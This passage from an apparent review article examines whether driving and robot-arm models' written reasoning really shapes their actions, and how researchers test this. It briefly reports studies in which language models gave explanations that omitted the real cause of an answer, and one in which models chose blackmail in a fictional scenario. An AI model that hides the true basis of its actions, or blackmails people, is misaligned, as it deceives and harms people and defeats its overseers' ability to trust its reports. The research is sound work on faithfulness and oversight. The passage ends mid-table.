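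Some recent designs still join two systems. *VLAD* (2025) combines a vision-language model with a separate driving system called VAD, and produces both paths and explanations. The combination reduced collisions by about 30%, which is good evidence that adding the language model improved the driving, but not that the explanations contributed. Each explanation takes 0.8 seconds to produce. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 11 metres in that time, so even an accurate explanation describes a slightly earlier situation.

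### OneVL: words from a side decoder

*Xiaomi OneVL* (Lu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving model whose explanation comes from much closer to the decision. It relies on *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that a network computes at each position in its input. Reasoning that a network does in its hidden states, without writing it out, is called latent reasoning.

OneVL receives a camera image, a driving command and the car's recent speed and positions, followed by fixed placeholder tokens. The network processes all of this in one pass, then generates the car's path with access to the hidden states at the placeholders. During training, two other networks take these hidden states as input. One predicts what the camera will see half a second and one second later, and the other, a language decoder, writes reasoning text. Both are absent when the car drives, though an engineer can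 attach the language decoder to get an explanation.

Leaving out the details, the connections are:

image, command, ego history → hidden states → path

image, hidden states → text

The text does not affect the path, so this is again a case of two outputs with a common cause. The decoder has an advantage over LINGO-1, though, because it reads numbers that are available to the part of the network that generates the path, which may be a form of privileged access.

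It is less than it seems, partly because the decoder also receives the camera image. It could use the image alone to report that a vehicle ahead is braking, even if the hidden states contained nothing about that vehicle. The hidden states may also contain information that has no effect on the path. In the last stage of training, Lu and colleagues adjust the driving network partly to make the text easier to produce, which could add such information. One check would be to keep the image but replace the hidden states with those from another scene. If the text stayed the same, it came from the image. If the text changed but the path didn't, the decoder was using information that didn't affect the driving.

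Lu and colleagues evaluated the text differently, comparing its final driving decision, such as maintaining speed and keeping the lane, with a reference annotation on 500 test scenes. The two matched exactly in 71.0% of cases, compared with 73.2% for a model that wrote out its reasoning before generating a path. They conclude that the decoder provides "faithful, human-readable explanations of the model's reasoning".

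The evidence doesn't support the word "faithful". A vision-language model wrote the reference annotations from labels of the objects and lanes in each scene, so they don't record how OneVL reached its decision. A high match with these annotations shows that the decoder can reproduce another system's account of the scene, but not that the text fits OneVL's own path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) found that the path matched all the stated actions in only 39% of scenarios.

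Training with the text improved the driving slightly. On NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores safety, comfort and progress, OneVL scored 88.84. Training it without the language decoder lowered the score to 88.53, while training it without the image-predicting decoder lowered it to 87.97. After training, removing the language decoder doesn't affect the driving, because the car doesn't use it to drive.

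Lu and colleagues suggest that future drivers could receive "real-time visual and verbal justifications for the vehicle's planning decisions", but the car works equally well without the component that would produce them.

### Helix: numbers between the fast and slow parts

Some humanoid robots have a similar gap between words and motion because their parts run at different speeds. The American robotics company Figure introduced one such system, Helix, in February 2025. Its vision-language model, which has 7 billion parameters, updates seven to nine times a second, while a much smaller network controls the upper body 200 times a second.

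Helix's slow part sends its fast part a list of numbers instead of written commands like those Hi Robot's upper network sends. The fast part combines this list with its own camera images and the robot's current position, and makes more than 20 adjustments before the next list arrives. Figure trained the two parts together, so the numbers can be whatever helps the movement and needn't correspond to any sentence.

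Numbers can be better engineering than a written command, since they can carry details of position and shape that a short sentence leaves out. But the system then has no sentence in the middle that anyone can inspect. If Helix, or a robot built like it, explains why it reached for a cup, some component has to put the explanation into words separately. Even a perfect translation of the slow part's numbers would leave out what the fast part did with its own images.

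### Why latent reasoning makes this more common

Written reasoning slows a robot down because a language model produces text one token at a time, and a reasoning VLA has to wait for the text before it moves. In *Latent Reasoning VLA*, Bai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note that robots that write out their reasoning may update their movements fewer than five times a second, and sometimes only about once. They first train their own VLA with written reasoning, then gradually replace the text with hidden states until no text is left. A separate action network turns the result into movement. This cuts the delay by up to 90% compared with methods that write the reasoning out.

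OneVL shows a similar time saving. On a dataset of scenes with roadworks, it took 4.71 seconds to produce a path, compared with 10.74 seconds for the version that wrote its reasoning first. Both are too slow for a moving car. A variant that calculates the whole path at once took 0.24 seconds on NAVSIM, but its score was somewhat lower, at 86.83.

Until recently, faster reasoning meant less accurate driving. Lu and colleagues adapted three earlier latent-reasoning methods to driving, and they scored between 83.92 and 84.84 on NAVSIM, below the 87.47 of a model that did no explicit reasoning. OneVL scored 88.84, slightly better than the 88.29 of the model that wrote its reasoning out, so a developer who cares only about driving now has little reason to keep the written reasoning.

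Some researchers also think that language is the wrong medium for controlling movement. Wu, Matsushima and Ota (2026), in *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action*, point out that one written step covers many short bursts of motion, so it bears only weakly and indirectly on what the arm should do at a given moment. *LaST-VLA* (2026) treats excessive reliance on language as a safety hazard in driving. *ColaVLA* (2025) likewise moves a driving model's reasoning into hidden states, and describes the result as interpretable.

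Wu and colleagues took unusual care to make the hidden reasoning matter. During training, a second copy of the network has to predict the right movements using the hidden "thoughts" of the first. They also removed one shortcut that could have let the action generator bypass those thoughts, although it still receives the camera images. On two real robots, average success on subtasks rose by 40.4% and 26.3% compared with π0.5, a VLA from Physical Intelligence. This is decent evidence that the thoughts are useful. They also seem more likely to guide the movement than OneVL's decoded text is, but the system never turns them into words.

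Customers, regulators and passengers will presumably keep asking robots to explain their actions. If the reasoning that guides a robot's movement isn't in language, developers can explain the movement only by adding a decoder or a narrator. The added text won't influence the movement unless developers feed it back into the controller.

The trend isn't inevitable, because written reasoning can also become faster. *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving* (Dinh and Khan, 2026) studies Alpamayo, a driving model that writes its reasoning before it produces a path. Dinh and Khan found that most of the text is routine and follows from the car's own past motion, while a small part depends on new visual evidence of something unexpected. They made the reasoning step about four times faster by giving the routine part to a specialised reasoner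 and leaving the rest to the original model. Alpamayo's text still comes before the path, so researchers can alter the text and see whether the path changes.

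## How researchers test whether the words matter

When a robot writes out its reasoning before it moves, researchers can edit that text, keep the camera images the same, and see whether the movement changes. Chen and colleagues instead compared separately trained models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* that such comparisons can't show whether a single trained model's movement depends on what its text says about a particular scene.

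### Two tests from language-model research

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether a language model's explanation would mention something that had influenced its answer. They gave the model a prompt with worked examples that favoured a particular answer. The model's answers shifted towards it, but its written reasoning gave other grounds and never mentioned the examples. Later researchers have planted hints in the same way. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports tests of six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1.

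In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited a model's reasoning by cutting it short, inserting a mistake and letting the model continue from there, replacing the text with dots, or rewording it. How much the model relied on its reasoning varied greatly between tasks. The full reasoning changed its answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

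Planting a cause can show that an explanation leaves out something important, while editing the text can show that it has no effect on what the robot does. A robot can pass one test and fail the other, as in the earlier puddle example, where the text triggers the brakes but omits the real cause. Lanham and colleagues therefore use each test to rule out one kind of failure, not to prove that the reasoning is faithful.

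Tests on robots also need a different measure of change. A multiple-choice answer either changes or it doesn't, but a car's path can shift by ten centimetres, and researchers have to decide whether that is a lot.

### Scoring coherence

The simplest test changes nothing. Researchers collect a model's texts and movements and count how often they agree.

In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) had three language models label the action stated in each driving text, and took the majority vote. These labels matched human labels almost perfectly on 200 samples. The researchers then classified the car's action as accelerating, maintaining speed or decelerating by comparing its current speed with the speed it planned next. Because "maintain speed" is ambiguous, they gave some texts and actions two labels and counted any overlap as agreement. They also averaged over distance instead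 of time, so that ten seconds at a red light wouldn't count five times as much as two seconds of driving.

A high score means the text is a good guide to what the car does, but some of the agreement may be chance. Suppose a car maintains its speed 90% of the time and its text reads "maintain speed" 90% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Pairing each text with the car's movement at another, randomly chosen moment would measure this chance agreement.

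A low score can also mislead, because the words and the matching action may come at different times. Nguyen and colleagues found that some cars slowed to a crawl well before an obstacle but kept generating instructions to slow down. Similarly, a robot arm can sensibly plan to grasp a pot several seconds before its fingers close.

Some researchers call this kind of agreement "faithfulness". *Do What You Say* (2025) defines a "faithfulness gap" as a mismatch between a robot's written plan and the physical outcome of its actions. In the terms used here, that is a gap in coherence.

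### Editing the text

To find out whether the text has any effect, researchers have to change it. For a driving model, the procedure is:

1. The model writes its reasoning for a scene and produces a path, and the researchers save both.
2. They edit the text.
3. They put the edited text in place of the original, and keep the camera images, the car's recent speed and positions, and the random seed the same.
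4. The model produces a new path.
5. The researchers measure the average distance between matching points on the two paths.

This compares the model with itself rather than with a good driver, so a large distance means the edit moved the path, possibly to somewhere safer.

Manalu and colleagues used five edits and a paraphrase. Here they are applied to an invented sentence, "Slow down because a pedestrian is crossing."

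| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete | No text |
| Filler | Dots, with the same number of tokens |
| Negate, using a fixed template | "The path is clear, so there is no need to slow down." |
| Mistake, written by a language model | "Speed up because the pedestrian has crossed." |
| Swap, using text from another scene | "Keep left to pass the parked van." |
| Paraphrase | "Reduce speed, as someone is walking across the road." |

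Researchers can delete the text and check whether the robot still takes the same path. If it does, the text wasn't necessary for that path. They can also replace the text with filler, such as dots, to test whether the model benefits only from the extra computation that goes with a longer input. If dots work as well as sentences, the benefit didn't come from the sentences' content.

Negations, mistakes and swaps keep the text fluent but change the decision it states. If the planned path also changes, the meaning of the text may matter. The evidence is much stronger if the path changes in the direction the new text calls for. The average distance between the original and new paths can't show this, because it is the same whether the car brakes or accelerates. Nguyen and colleagues therefore measured how far forward the car planned to travel, which should fall when the inserted text calls for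 braking and rise when it calls for acceleration.

Experiments that replace bad text with good are harder to interpret. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, researchers gave a simulated arm an instruction naming the wrong object, then replaced its reasoning with text naming the right one. The arm succeeded more often, but this could be because the misleading reasoning was gone or because the new reasoning helped. Testing the arm with the same wrong instruction and no reasoning would separate the two effects. Even with the corrected reasoning, the arm did worse than it did with a correct instruction. Either the wrong instruction still influenced it directly, or the arm had trouble handling two contradictory texts.

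Researchers working with robot arms often measure only whether the task succeeded, and the overall success rate can hide many changes in individual attempts. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) corrected an arm's reasoning while the model was writing it. The success rate barely changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%, but 145 of the 1,509 attempts ended differently, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures.

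### Controls

Inserting text can disturb a model even if the text is harmless. To check for this, researchers remove the model's own text and put it back unchanged, which should make no difference to the movement. Nguyen and colleagues found a difference of exactly zero in 24 such experiments. In complete simulated drives, where tiny differences can build up, cars with re-inserted text were on average 0.6 metres behind after 5.9 seconds, a gap statistically indistinguishable from zero.

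The check in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* was less clean because the software accidentally gave the re-inserted text two sets of the markers that show where reasoning starts and ends. At the one moment the researchers checked, re-insertion changed the arm's first action by up to 0.024, about a quarter of the largest component of that movement. They didn't measure how this affected success over whole attempts. The extra markers could have made the reported effects look larger or smaller, but they couldn't have guided the arm to the right object, because they contain no information about it.

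A paraphrase is the other main control. Lanham and colleagues used paraphrases to look for hidden codes. If a model had stored useful information in its exact choice of words, rewording the text should have lowered its accuracy, but accuracy stayed about the same. For Manalu and colleagues, the paraphrase serves as a baseline. It should change the path only a little, and any change it does cause shows how sensitive the model is to wording alone. They subtract this from the effect of each edit, scene by scene:

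effect of meaning = change after the edit − change after the paraphrase

This is called a paired contrast. Here is an example with invented numbers, in metres:

| Scene | Negation | Paraphrase | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Reversing the explanation's meaning moves the robot's path by 0.5 metres, but rewording alone moves it by 0.3 metres, so only 0.2 metres can be attributed to the change in meaning. Without the paraphrase as a control, the full 0.5 metres would appear to come from meaning. In the third scene, the paraphrase moved the path more than the negation did, which is why researchers need many scenes.

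To judge whether 0.2 metres is a lot, Manalu and colleagues blank the cameras and measure how far the path moves. If blanking them moves this car's path by 2.5 metres on average, the effect of meaning is 0.2 ÷ 2.5, or 8% of the effect of blinding the car. (In the four real driving models they tested, the largest effect of a change in meaning was about a fifth of the camera effect.)

The 8% is the text's effect as a percentage of the cameras' effect, so it doesn't mean the images are responsible for the other 92%. It also depends on how much the car uses its cameras. If the car mostly continued its recent motion and hardly used them, blanking them might move the path by only 0.4 metres. The same 0.2 metres would then be 50%, although the text had no more influence than before.

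### Stopping early: Fast ECoT's "action faithfulness"

Researchers can also interrupt the reasoning and force the robot to act on what it has written so far. If the robot takes the same action as it would have with the full text, the remaining text made no difference to that action.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast ECoT*, used this test on a robot arm. ECoT, short for embodied chain-of-thought, is a type of VLA that writes a fixed series of steps before each movement, including a plan, a subtask, a motion and a list of visible objects. Fast ECoT reuses steps from a moment earlier so that it can generate the new ones in parallel. In simulation, this cut the time per action from about 5.0 to 2.2 seconds, and a version that acts without waiting for the new reasoning took 0.7 seconds. Duan and colleagues wanted to know whether these shortcuts had weakened the connection between text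 and action. They defined "action faithfulness" as:

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

A is the action after the complete reasoning, and A_i is the action if the robot has to act after i steps. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding numbers in the two actions. In an invented example, if the full reasoning leads to the action (2, 0, −1) and stopping after the plan leads to (1, 0, 1), the score is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. Duan and colleagues take a higher score to mean greater faithfulness, because the action depended more on the steps that were cut.

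Over 1,000 time steps, Fast ECoT scored about the same as ordinary ECoT at most stopping points, and slightly lower when stopped before the list of visible objects. The version that acts without waiting generally scored lower, probably because its text lagged further behind its movements.

The score was also low when the robot wrote no reasoning at all, meaning it acted nearly as it would have with the full text. This counts against the claim that the text explains the action. If the action depended mainly on the text, removing all of it should change the action most. Duan and colleagues suggest the score was low because they built on OpenVLA, a model that originally acted without writing anything. That is plausible, but it also means the robot could often find its action without the reasoning. The higher scores when the reasoning stopped partway may partly reflect confusion, since half-finished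 reasoning is less familiar to such a robot than none.

The measure also has no paraphrase baseline, so a robot whose arm moved in a random direction whenever someone interrupted its reasoning would get an excellent score.

### Removing the object from the image

All these edits leave the scene unchanged. Researchers can also test whether a stated cause matters by removing it from the scene and having the model generate new reasoning and a new path.

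Manalu and colleagues edited recorded driving footage to remove the object named in the model's text. They located the object in every camera view and frame, then used an image editor to fill in the background. They chose an editor that also removes shadows and reflections and that five human raters preferred to two alternatives. They discarded scenes where traces of the object remained, such as the red glow of a deleted car's tail lights.

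If the new text no longer mentions the pedestrian and the car no longer brakes, the pedestrian influenced both. But it may have affected the text and the braking separately, as with Foutter and colleagues' fallen tree. If only the text changes, the car would have braked without the pedestrian. That is evidence against the explanation but doesn't disprove it, because a red light behind the pedestrian could have been enough on its own to stop the car. If only the path changes, the model is still describing someone who isn't there, so its text is ungrounded.

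A small editing flaw could also change the robot's path. Removing an irrelevant object of about the same size, such as a parked bicycle, would show how much of the change comes from the editing.

### Looking inside the network

Attention analysis measures how much weight a VLA gives to each earlier piece of text and image while it generates a movement, without changing the input. Researchers then add up the weights on the text. A high total suggests that the text was involved, but it is a poor measure of how much the words mattered. By that stage, the hidden states at the word "pedestrian" may also contain information from the image, so attention to the word can be an indirect way of using the image. A low total is inconclusive too, since a single word like "stop" could decide the action. Researchers can get better evidence with an intervention, in which they block the connection from text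 to action and see what changes.

A related method, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a model's answer and to its explanation, then compares the two. In a car, it could show whether the same part of the image contributed to both the braking and the word "pedestrian". A match would be encouraging, but we would also expect one if the image had caused both separately.

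*Probes* are small classifiers that researchers train to detect a particular piece of information in a model's hidden states. Researchers could save a car's hidden states just before it generates the first word of its explanation, then train a probe on them to predict whether the car will brake. If the probe works on new scenes and does better than a similar one trained only on the image, the decision to brake may have come before the explanation. The comparison is needed because the hidden states also contain information about pedestrians, which a probe could use to predict braking before any decision has been made. Even if the probe does better, the car might not use the information it found. To check, researchers could alter that part of the hidden states and see whether the braking changes.

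### Testing the tests

Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent way to learn how the model reached its answers. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided this problem by creating models with different reasons for the same answer. For example, they made one version of a language model treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" to "Is Rihanna a singer?", but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first. A good test should score that explanation higher than "she is a lawyer" for the first model.

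Zaman and Srivastava tried seven tests, including all four from Lanham and colleagues, and found that they often did no better than chance. Tests that gave a numerical score did better than those that gave a yes or no, which is mildly encouraging for robotics because changes in movement are already numerical. *CASE* (2026), a paper on making written reasoning more faithful, cites Zaman and Srivastava as showing that filler and early stopping are among the most reliable tests. Both findings can be true if none of the tests is very reliable. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses the existing tests only as proxies for faithfulness.

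Another weakness of hand-written edits is that a model may ignore them. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied language models that sometimes chose to blackmail someone in a fictional scenario. Sentences that the researchers wrote to discourage this, or copied from elsewhere, had small and unstable effects on the decision. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. The models often ignored or quickly overrode text that didn't fit, and they sometimes restored an idea later in their reasoning after the researchers had deleted it.

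An edit to a robot's text can disappear in the same way. DeepThinkVLA, the robot-arm model in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, writes new reasoning every ten simulation steps, so the researchers had to edit it each time.

Researchers could avoid unnatural edits by having a robot write about the same image many times and comparing the movements that follow different texts. Karnik and colleagues found scenes where six attempts by the same model contradicted one another. Because the image is the same and chance determines the text, a consistent difference in movement would have to come from the text. This method works only where the model's reasoning varies, which probably excludes many routine movements.

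### Errors of inference

A robot's explanation can match its actions without influencing them, because a common cause can produce both. Of the three driving models Nguyen and colleagues tested, the one whose text best matched its actions was also the one that didn't seem to respond to the text's meaning.

If deleting a model's text doesn't change its action, that doesn't prove the model ignores the text. When the image and the text both indicate that a lorry is blocking the lane, the image may be enough for the model to choose the same action without the text. In fog, the text might still determine what the model does. Researchers therefore need to include some scenes where the image alone doesn't settle which action to take. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, swapping object names in the reasoning hurt performance most in tasks where only language specified the goal.

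A large effect can be misleading too, especially when researchers delete the text, because a model that has always had text may behave oddly without it. Unfamiliar images can also inflate the effect of text by making the model's vision less reliable. Nguyen and colleagues used a simulator to test two models trained on real roads, and they regard the effects they found as an upper limit.

Comparing several edits to a robot's text helps researchers tell whether the robot responds to the meaning or is just disrupted by the change. Karnik and colleagues measured how often the gripper command changed when they altered DeepThinkVLA's text. It changed 18.6% of the time with no text, 22.2% with gibberish, 19.1% with correct reasoning and 18.8% when they reversed the stated action. None of these edits detectably changed how closely the gripper approached its target. Altering the text affected the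 arm's commands, but there was little sign that the arm followed what the text said.

Even if a model follows its text, the text may not give the true reason for the action. Macar and colleagues showed this with multiple-choice questions that came with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They collected reasoning that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, then gave that reasoning to the same model with the hint removed. The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the hinted answer. The text influenced the answer but left out the hint that had shaped the text. If a robot's text left out a cause like this, editing the text would not reveal it. Researchers would have to guess the cause and test their guess by adding it to the scene or removing it.

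## Robot arms that write out their reasoning before moving

Robot arms suit these tests well because researchers can easily check whether an attempt succeeded, for example by seeing whether the bowl is on the plate. They can also repeat the same attempt in a simulator with different text as often as they like.

### From image to text to movement

Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, brought written reasoning into VLAs with ECoT, the design that Fast ECoT later sped up. An ECoT robot told to put corn in a pot first restates the task, writes a plan ("move to the corn", "grasp and lift it") and picks the current subtask, giving a reason such as that it hasn't grasped the corn yet. It then writes which way to move, where its gripper is in the image and where the visible objects are. Finally, it outputs the movement as seven numbers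 that set the change in the hand's position and angle and control the gripper.

All this takes about 350 tokens, compared with seven for a VLA that outputs only the movement. Developers accept the delay because the text improves performance. On tasks that differed from the training examples, ECoT succeeded 28 percentage points more often than OpenVLA, the model it was based on.

DeepThinkVLA, the model behind several experiments in the previous section, writes less and moves more per step. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, describe a loop that works like this:

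1. The network receives a camera image and an instruction, such as "turn on the stove".
2. It writes a short paragraph, one token at a time. For the stove, the text notes where the stove and the arm are, says that the knob needs turning, and ends "Turn the knob on the stove."
3. The software adds 70 empty slots after the text, enough for ten small movements of seven numbers each. The network fills all 70 at once.
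4. The arm carries out the ten movements, and the loop starts again with a new image.

While filling the slots, the network has access to the instruction, the image and the other slots as well as the text, so it can fill a slot without using the text.

Filling the slots all at once greatly improves performance. When Yin and colleagues trained an existing VLA, π0-FAST, to write reasoning and then produce its movements token by token, its average success on the LIBERO tasks fell from 85.5% to 81.3%. With both the reasoning and the slots, success rose to 96.8%. A version with the slots but no reasoning text, in training or afterwards, reached 92.7%, so about seven of the 11 points gained over π0-FAST came without any text, and adding it brought the other four or so.

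### A person corrects the text

ECoT gave the first sign that the written reasoning could steer an arm. On the hardest tasks in their evaluation, Zawalski and colleagues let a person give feedback once per attempt, used it to rewrite the robot's reasoning, and had the robot act on the new version. The success rate rose from 32% to 80%.

This large effect on a physical robot shows that the arm's movements responded to the text. It is weaker evidence that they depend on the text the robot writes for itself. The person could see what was going wrong and supplied knowledge that the robot lacked when it was about to fail. A robot could respond to a correction like that and still compute most of its ordinary movements from the image. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that their model could state one plan and carry out another.

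### Swapping the names of objects

*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, by Trinh, Azam and colleagues, reports a more controlled experiment on DeepThinkVLA. It uses LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten simulated tasks at the same table, such as turning on the stove, opening a drawer or putting the wine bottle on the rack. Since every task is possible in the same scene, the opening image doesn't show which one the person wants.

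The researchers wrote a program that replaces each object name in a text with another and changes nothing else. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They applied it to the instruction, to the robot's reasoning, or to neither, and ran 600 attempts in each of four conditions. In every condition, an attempt counted as a success if the robot completed the original task.

| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success |
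|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct | 59.3% |

The main comparison is between the last two rows. In both, the arm had the same wrong instruction and starting positions, and only the reasoning differed. The researchers got the correct reasoning by giving the network the correct instruction and the current image, then keeping only the text it wrote. They then gave the network this text with the wrong instruction and had it choose its movements again. The correct instruction could reach the arm only through the text, and success rose by 47.8 points.

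Success rose on all ten tasks, but very unevenly. It rose from 3.3% to 90.0% for turning on the stove, but only from 0% to 10.0% for putting the wine bottle on the rack. This may be because the program changes nouns but not verbs. "Turn on the cream cheese box" still suggests the stove, because no other task in the set involves turning something on. An instruction to put one wrong object on another provides much less information about the intended task, so it may conflict more with the correct reasoning.

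Before running the last condition, Trinh and colleagues wrote down their hypothesis that the arm learns which object to act on from its reasoning and not from the instruction. If so, correct reasoning should have brought success to within 5 to 15 points of the normal rate. The remaining gap was 38.0 points, and they report their prediction as falsified. Correct reasoning improved success by 47.8 points, but this was only 56% of the success lost to the wrong instruction, so the text only partly controlled the arm.

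Contrary to another of their expectations, wrong reasoning did less harm than a wrong instruction. Wrong reasoning with a correct instruction lowered performance by 20.8 points, compared with 38.0 for a wrong instruction with correct reasoning. Ten tasks are too few to be confident about that difference, and the program was applied somewhat differently in the two cases. But the result fits the idea that the instruction can affect the movement without going through the reasoning.

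In videos of five attempts with wrong reasoning, the instruction was to turn on the stove, but the program had put a different name in the reasoning each time. When the name was "basket", "moka pot" or "milk", none of which was on the table, the arm turned on the stove anyway. When it was "cream cheese" or "cream cheese box", the arm went for the cream cheese, which was there. In one of these, the reasoning ended "Turn the knob on the cream cheese", and the arm never touched the stove's knob. Five videos of one task are weak evidence, but they suggest that wrong reasoning does the most damage when the arm can act on it.

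### A second instruction

Yin and colleagues found that DeepThinkVLA, when given a correct instruction, performs almost as well without its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with placeholders lowered success on LIBERO-Goal by at most one point. Wrong reasoning, however, lowers success by about 20 points.

These results fit together if the text works like a second instruction. The arm can manage without the text, but the text influences its actions when present. Yin and colleagues similarly suggest that the network uses coherent reasoning when it has some and otherwise relies on what it has learned about how to move based on images.

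In a normal attempt, the instruction and the reasoning both mention the stove, and either might have been enough to make the arm turn it on. This makes it harder to judge whether an explanation is faithful. "I turned the knob because you asked me to turn on the stove" is true, because the request affected the movement, either directly or through the reasoning. "I turned the knob because I had reasoned that the knob needed turning" is much more doubtful, because the arm would almost certainly have turned it without the reasoning.

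The influence also seems stronger for what the arm acts on than for how it moves. Karnik and colleagues, whose experiment the previous section described, reversed the action stated in DeepThinkVLA's text and found little sign that the gripper followed it. Trinh and colleagues changed the object and found a large effect. The two experiments measured different things, so the contrast is suggestive at best. A difference would make sense, though, because once the arm has a goal, the image already shows how to move towards it and a written direction adds little.

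The results with nonsense text are less clear. When Yin and colleagues replaced the reasoning with random content, success on LIBERO-Goal fell to 60.2%, lower than in the object-name experiment. Trinh and colleagues, however, found random tokens less harmful than wrong names. The two groups presumably generated the random text differently.

The relative influence of the reasoning and the instruction may be quite different in other models. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of another VLA, GraspVLA, in which researchers paired the reasoning for one task with the instruction for a different one. The arm completed the task described in the reasoning in 94.2% of trials and never completed the one it was instructed to do.

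### When the image already settles the task

Trinh and colleagues chose the LIBERO-Goal task set because it is unusual. In earlier experiments, they had put wrong object names into the reasoning on all four LIBERO sets, and this did much less damage on the other three than on LIBERO-Goal.

| Set | Cost of wrong names | What the image gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | 19.3 points | Nothing, as ten tasks share one scene |
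| Spatial | 6.2 points | The goal is always to put a bowl on a plate, and the starting layout differs by task |
| Long | 4.7 points | Eight of the nine scenes have only one task |
| Object | 3.2 points | Each task has its own scene |

An arm that has learned that a certain kitchen always means "put both moka pots on the stove" can recognise the kitchen and do the task, largely regardless of what it writes as its reasoning or whether it writes any. LIBERO-Object is the clearest example. Each instruction names an item to put in the basket, but each item also has its own scene, so an arm that remembers the scenes from training can work out the item from the image alone.

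Four sets are too few to establish a rule, and the researchers hadn't planned this comparison as a formal test. The explanation is still sensible, and it implies that people can't rely on a robot's account of itself just because it matches what the robot does. A factory arm that does one job at one station is in much the same position as the arm in LIBERO-Object. Its reasoning will nearly always match its actions, because both follow from the scene, but will have almost no effect on them. A household robot that might have to fetch any of 20 things from the same worktop has more use for written reasoning.

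### The right answer and the wrong block

If words matter most when the image leaves the task open, a quiz should be a good place to see an arm follow its reasoning. *RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets up such a quiz in simulation. The robot receives a multiple-choice question and a list matching lettered blocks to answers. It has to pick up the right block and put it in a grey zone. The questions cover arithmetic, school word problems and general knowledge, with four or ten blocks on the table. The blocks' positions and the letters change between attempts, so the robot can't work out the answer from the image alone.

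Most VLAs learned to pick up blocks without learning to choose the right one. π0, a model from Physical Intelligence, grasped a block in 98.4% of attempts but completed the task in only 12.7%. A robot that always delivered a random block would succeed in 17.5%, the average of a one-in-four and a one-in-ten chance. The best of the nine models, π0.5, reached 21.8%. The lettered blocks weren't the problem, since two of the models got much the same results with toy cars, playing cards and shoes.

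None of these arms wrote out an answer before moving, so Yu and colleagues built ReasoningVLA, which solves the question in text, names the block and then moves. Its average success rate was 16.0%, compared with 10.7% for a similar model without the text. On the simplest questions, arithmetic with four blocks, the rates were 27.0% and 18.4%. The text helped, but the arm still did about as well as one that guessed.

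When the arm failed, its written reasoning was usually still correct. Yu and colleagues examined failed arithmetic attempts in which the arm had grasped a block. In 89.9% of them, the reasoning had identified the correct block but the arm had taken another. The reasoning was wrong in only 6.7%. For example, a robot might write that 47 plus 38 is 85, identify block C as the answer, and then pick up block A. These percentages cover only failed attempts, so they don't show how often the arm departed from its text overall. The SEAL paper, which presents a method for making arms follow their written plans, likewise reports correct plans followed by failed movements.

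The design of ReasoningVLA shows how a written answer can fail to affect the robot's movement. After the text, the network adds eight special tokens, and a separate action network generates the movement from the hidden states at those eight positions. The action network doesn't receive the text directly. The first network computes the hidden states from the image and the question as well as the text, and training doesn't require them to encode the name of the chosen block.

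A less damning possibility is that the name does affect the arm's movement, but the arm is bad at finding the block with a C on it. Telling the arm to "pick up block C", with no question to solve, would separate the two explanations. If it still took the wrong block, the problem would be in matching words to things on the table, and better reasoning wouldn't help. The text is useless as an explanation of what the robot did in either case.

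The tasks may partly explain why DeepThinkVLA acts on a name in its text and ReasoningVLA mostly doesn't. DeepThinkVLA had practised the same ten jobs with the same few objects, so the word "stove" always went with the same kind of movement. In the quiz, "block C" could be anywhere and went with a different answer every time.

### Reasoning as a training signal only

One response to these problems is to use reasoning text to train a robot but drop it when the robot acts. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), from Xiaomi Robotics and several universities, proposes this approach. The researchers assembled reasoning text for 2,592 hours of robot recordings, which they describe as the largest such collection, and trained a VLA called ERVLA on it.

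ERVLA uses reasoning dropout, a technique Chen and colleagues had introduced earlier. During training, a switch in each example sets whether the network writes its reasoning, so the network learns to move the robot both with and without it. The switch stays off when the robot is working. On LIBERO-Plus, which varies conditions such as camera angle, lighting and instruction wording, ERVLA succeeded in 86.9% of attempts, compared with 70.8% for the same design trained without any reasoning text.

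The researchers say they dropped the text because mistakes in it carry over into the movement. They found that a model that wrote its reasoning and then its movements, token by token, got slightly worse as they added more recordings with reasoning text, losing up to 3.6 points on the VLABench benchmark. If they are right, the text in that model did influence the arm, but it made the movements worse, and a developer who wants a better arm will naturally remove that influence.

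They also tested which kinds of text are worth having. Starting from a model that succeeded in 19.0% of VLABench tasks, they added one kind at a time:

| Text added in training | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Path to follow in the image | +4.8 points |
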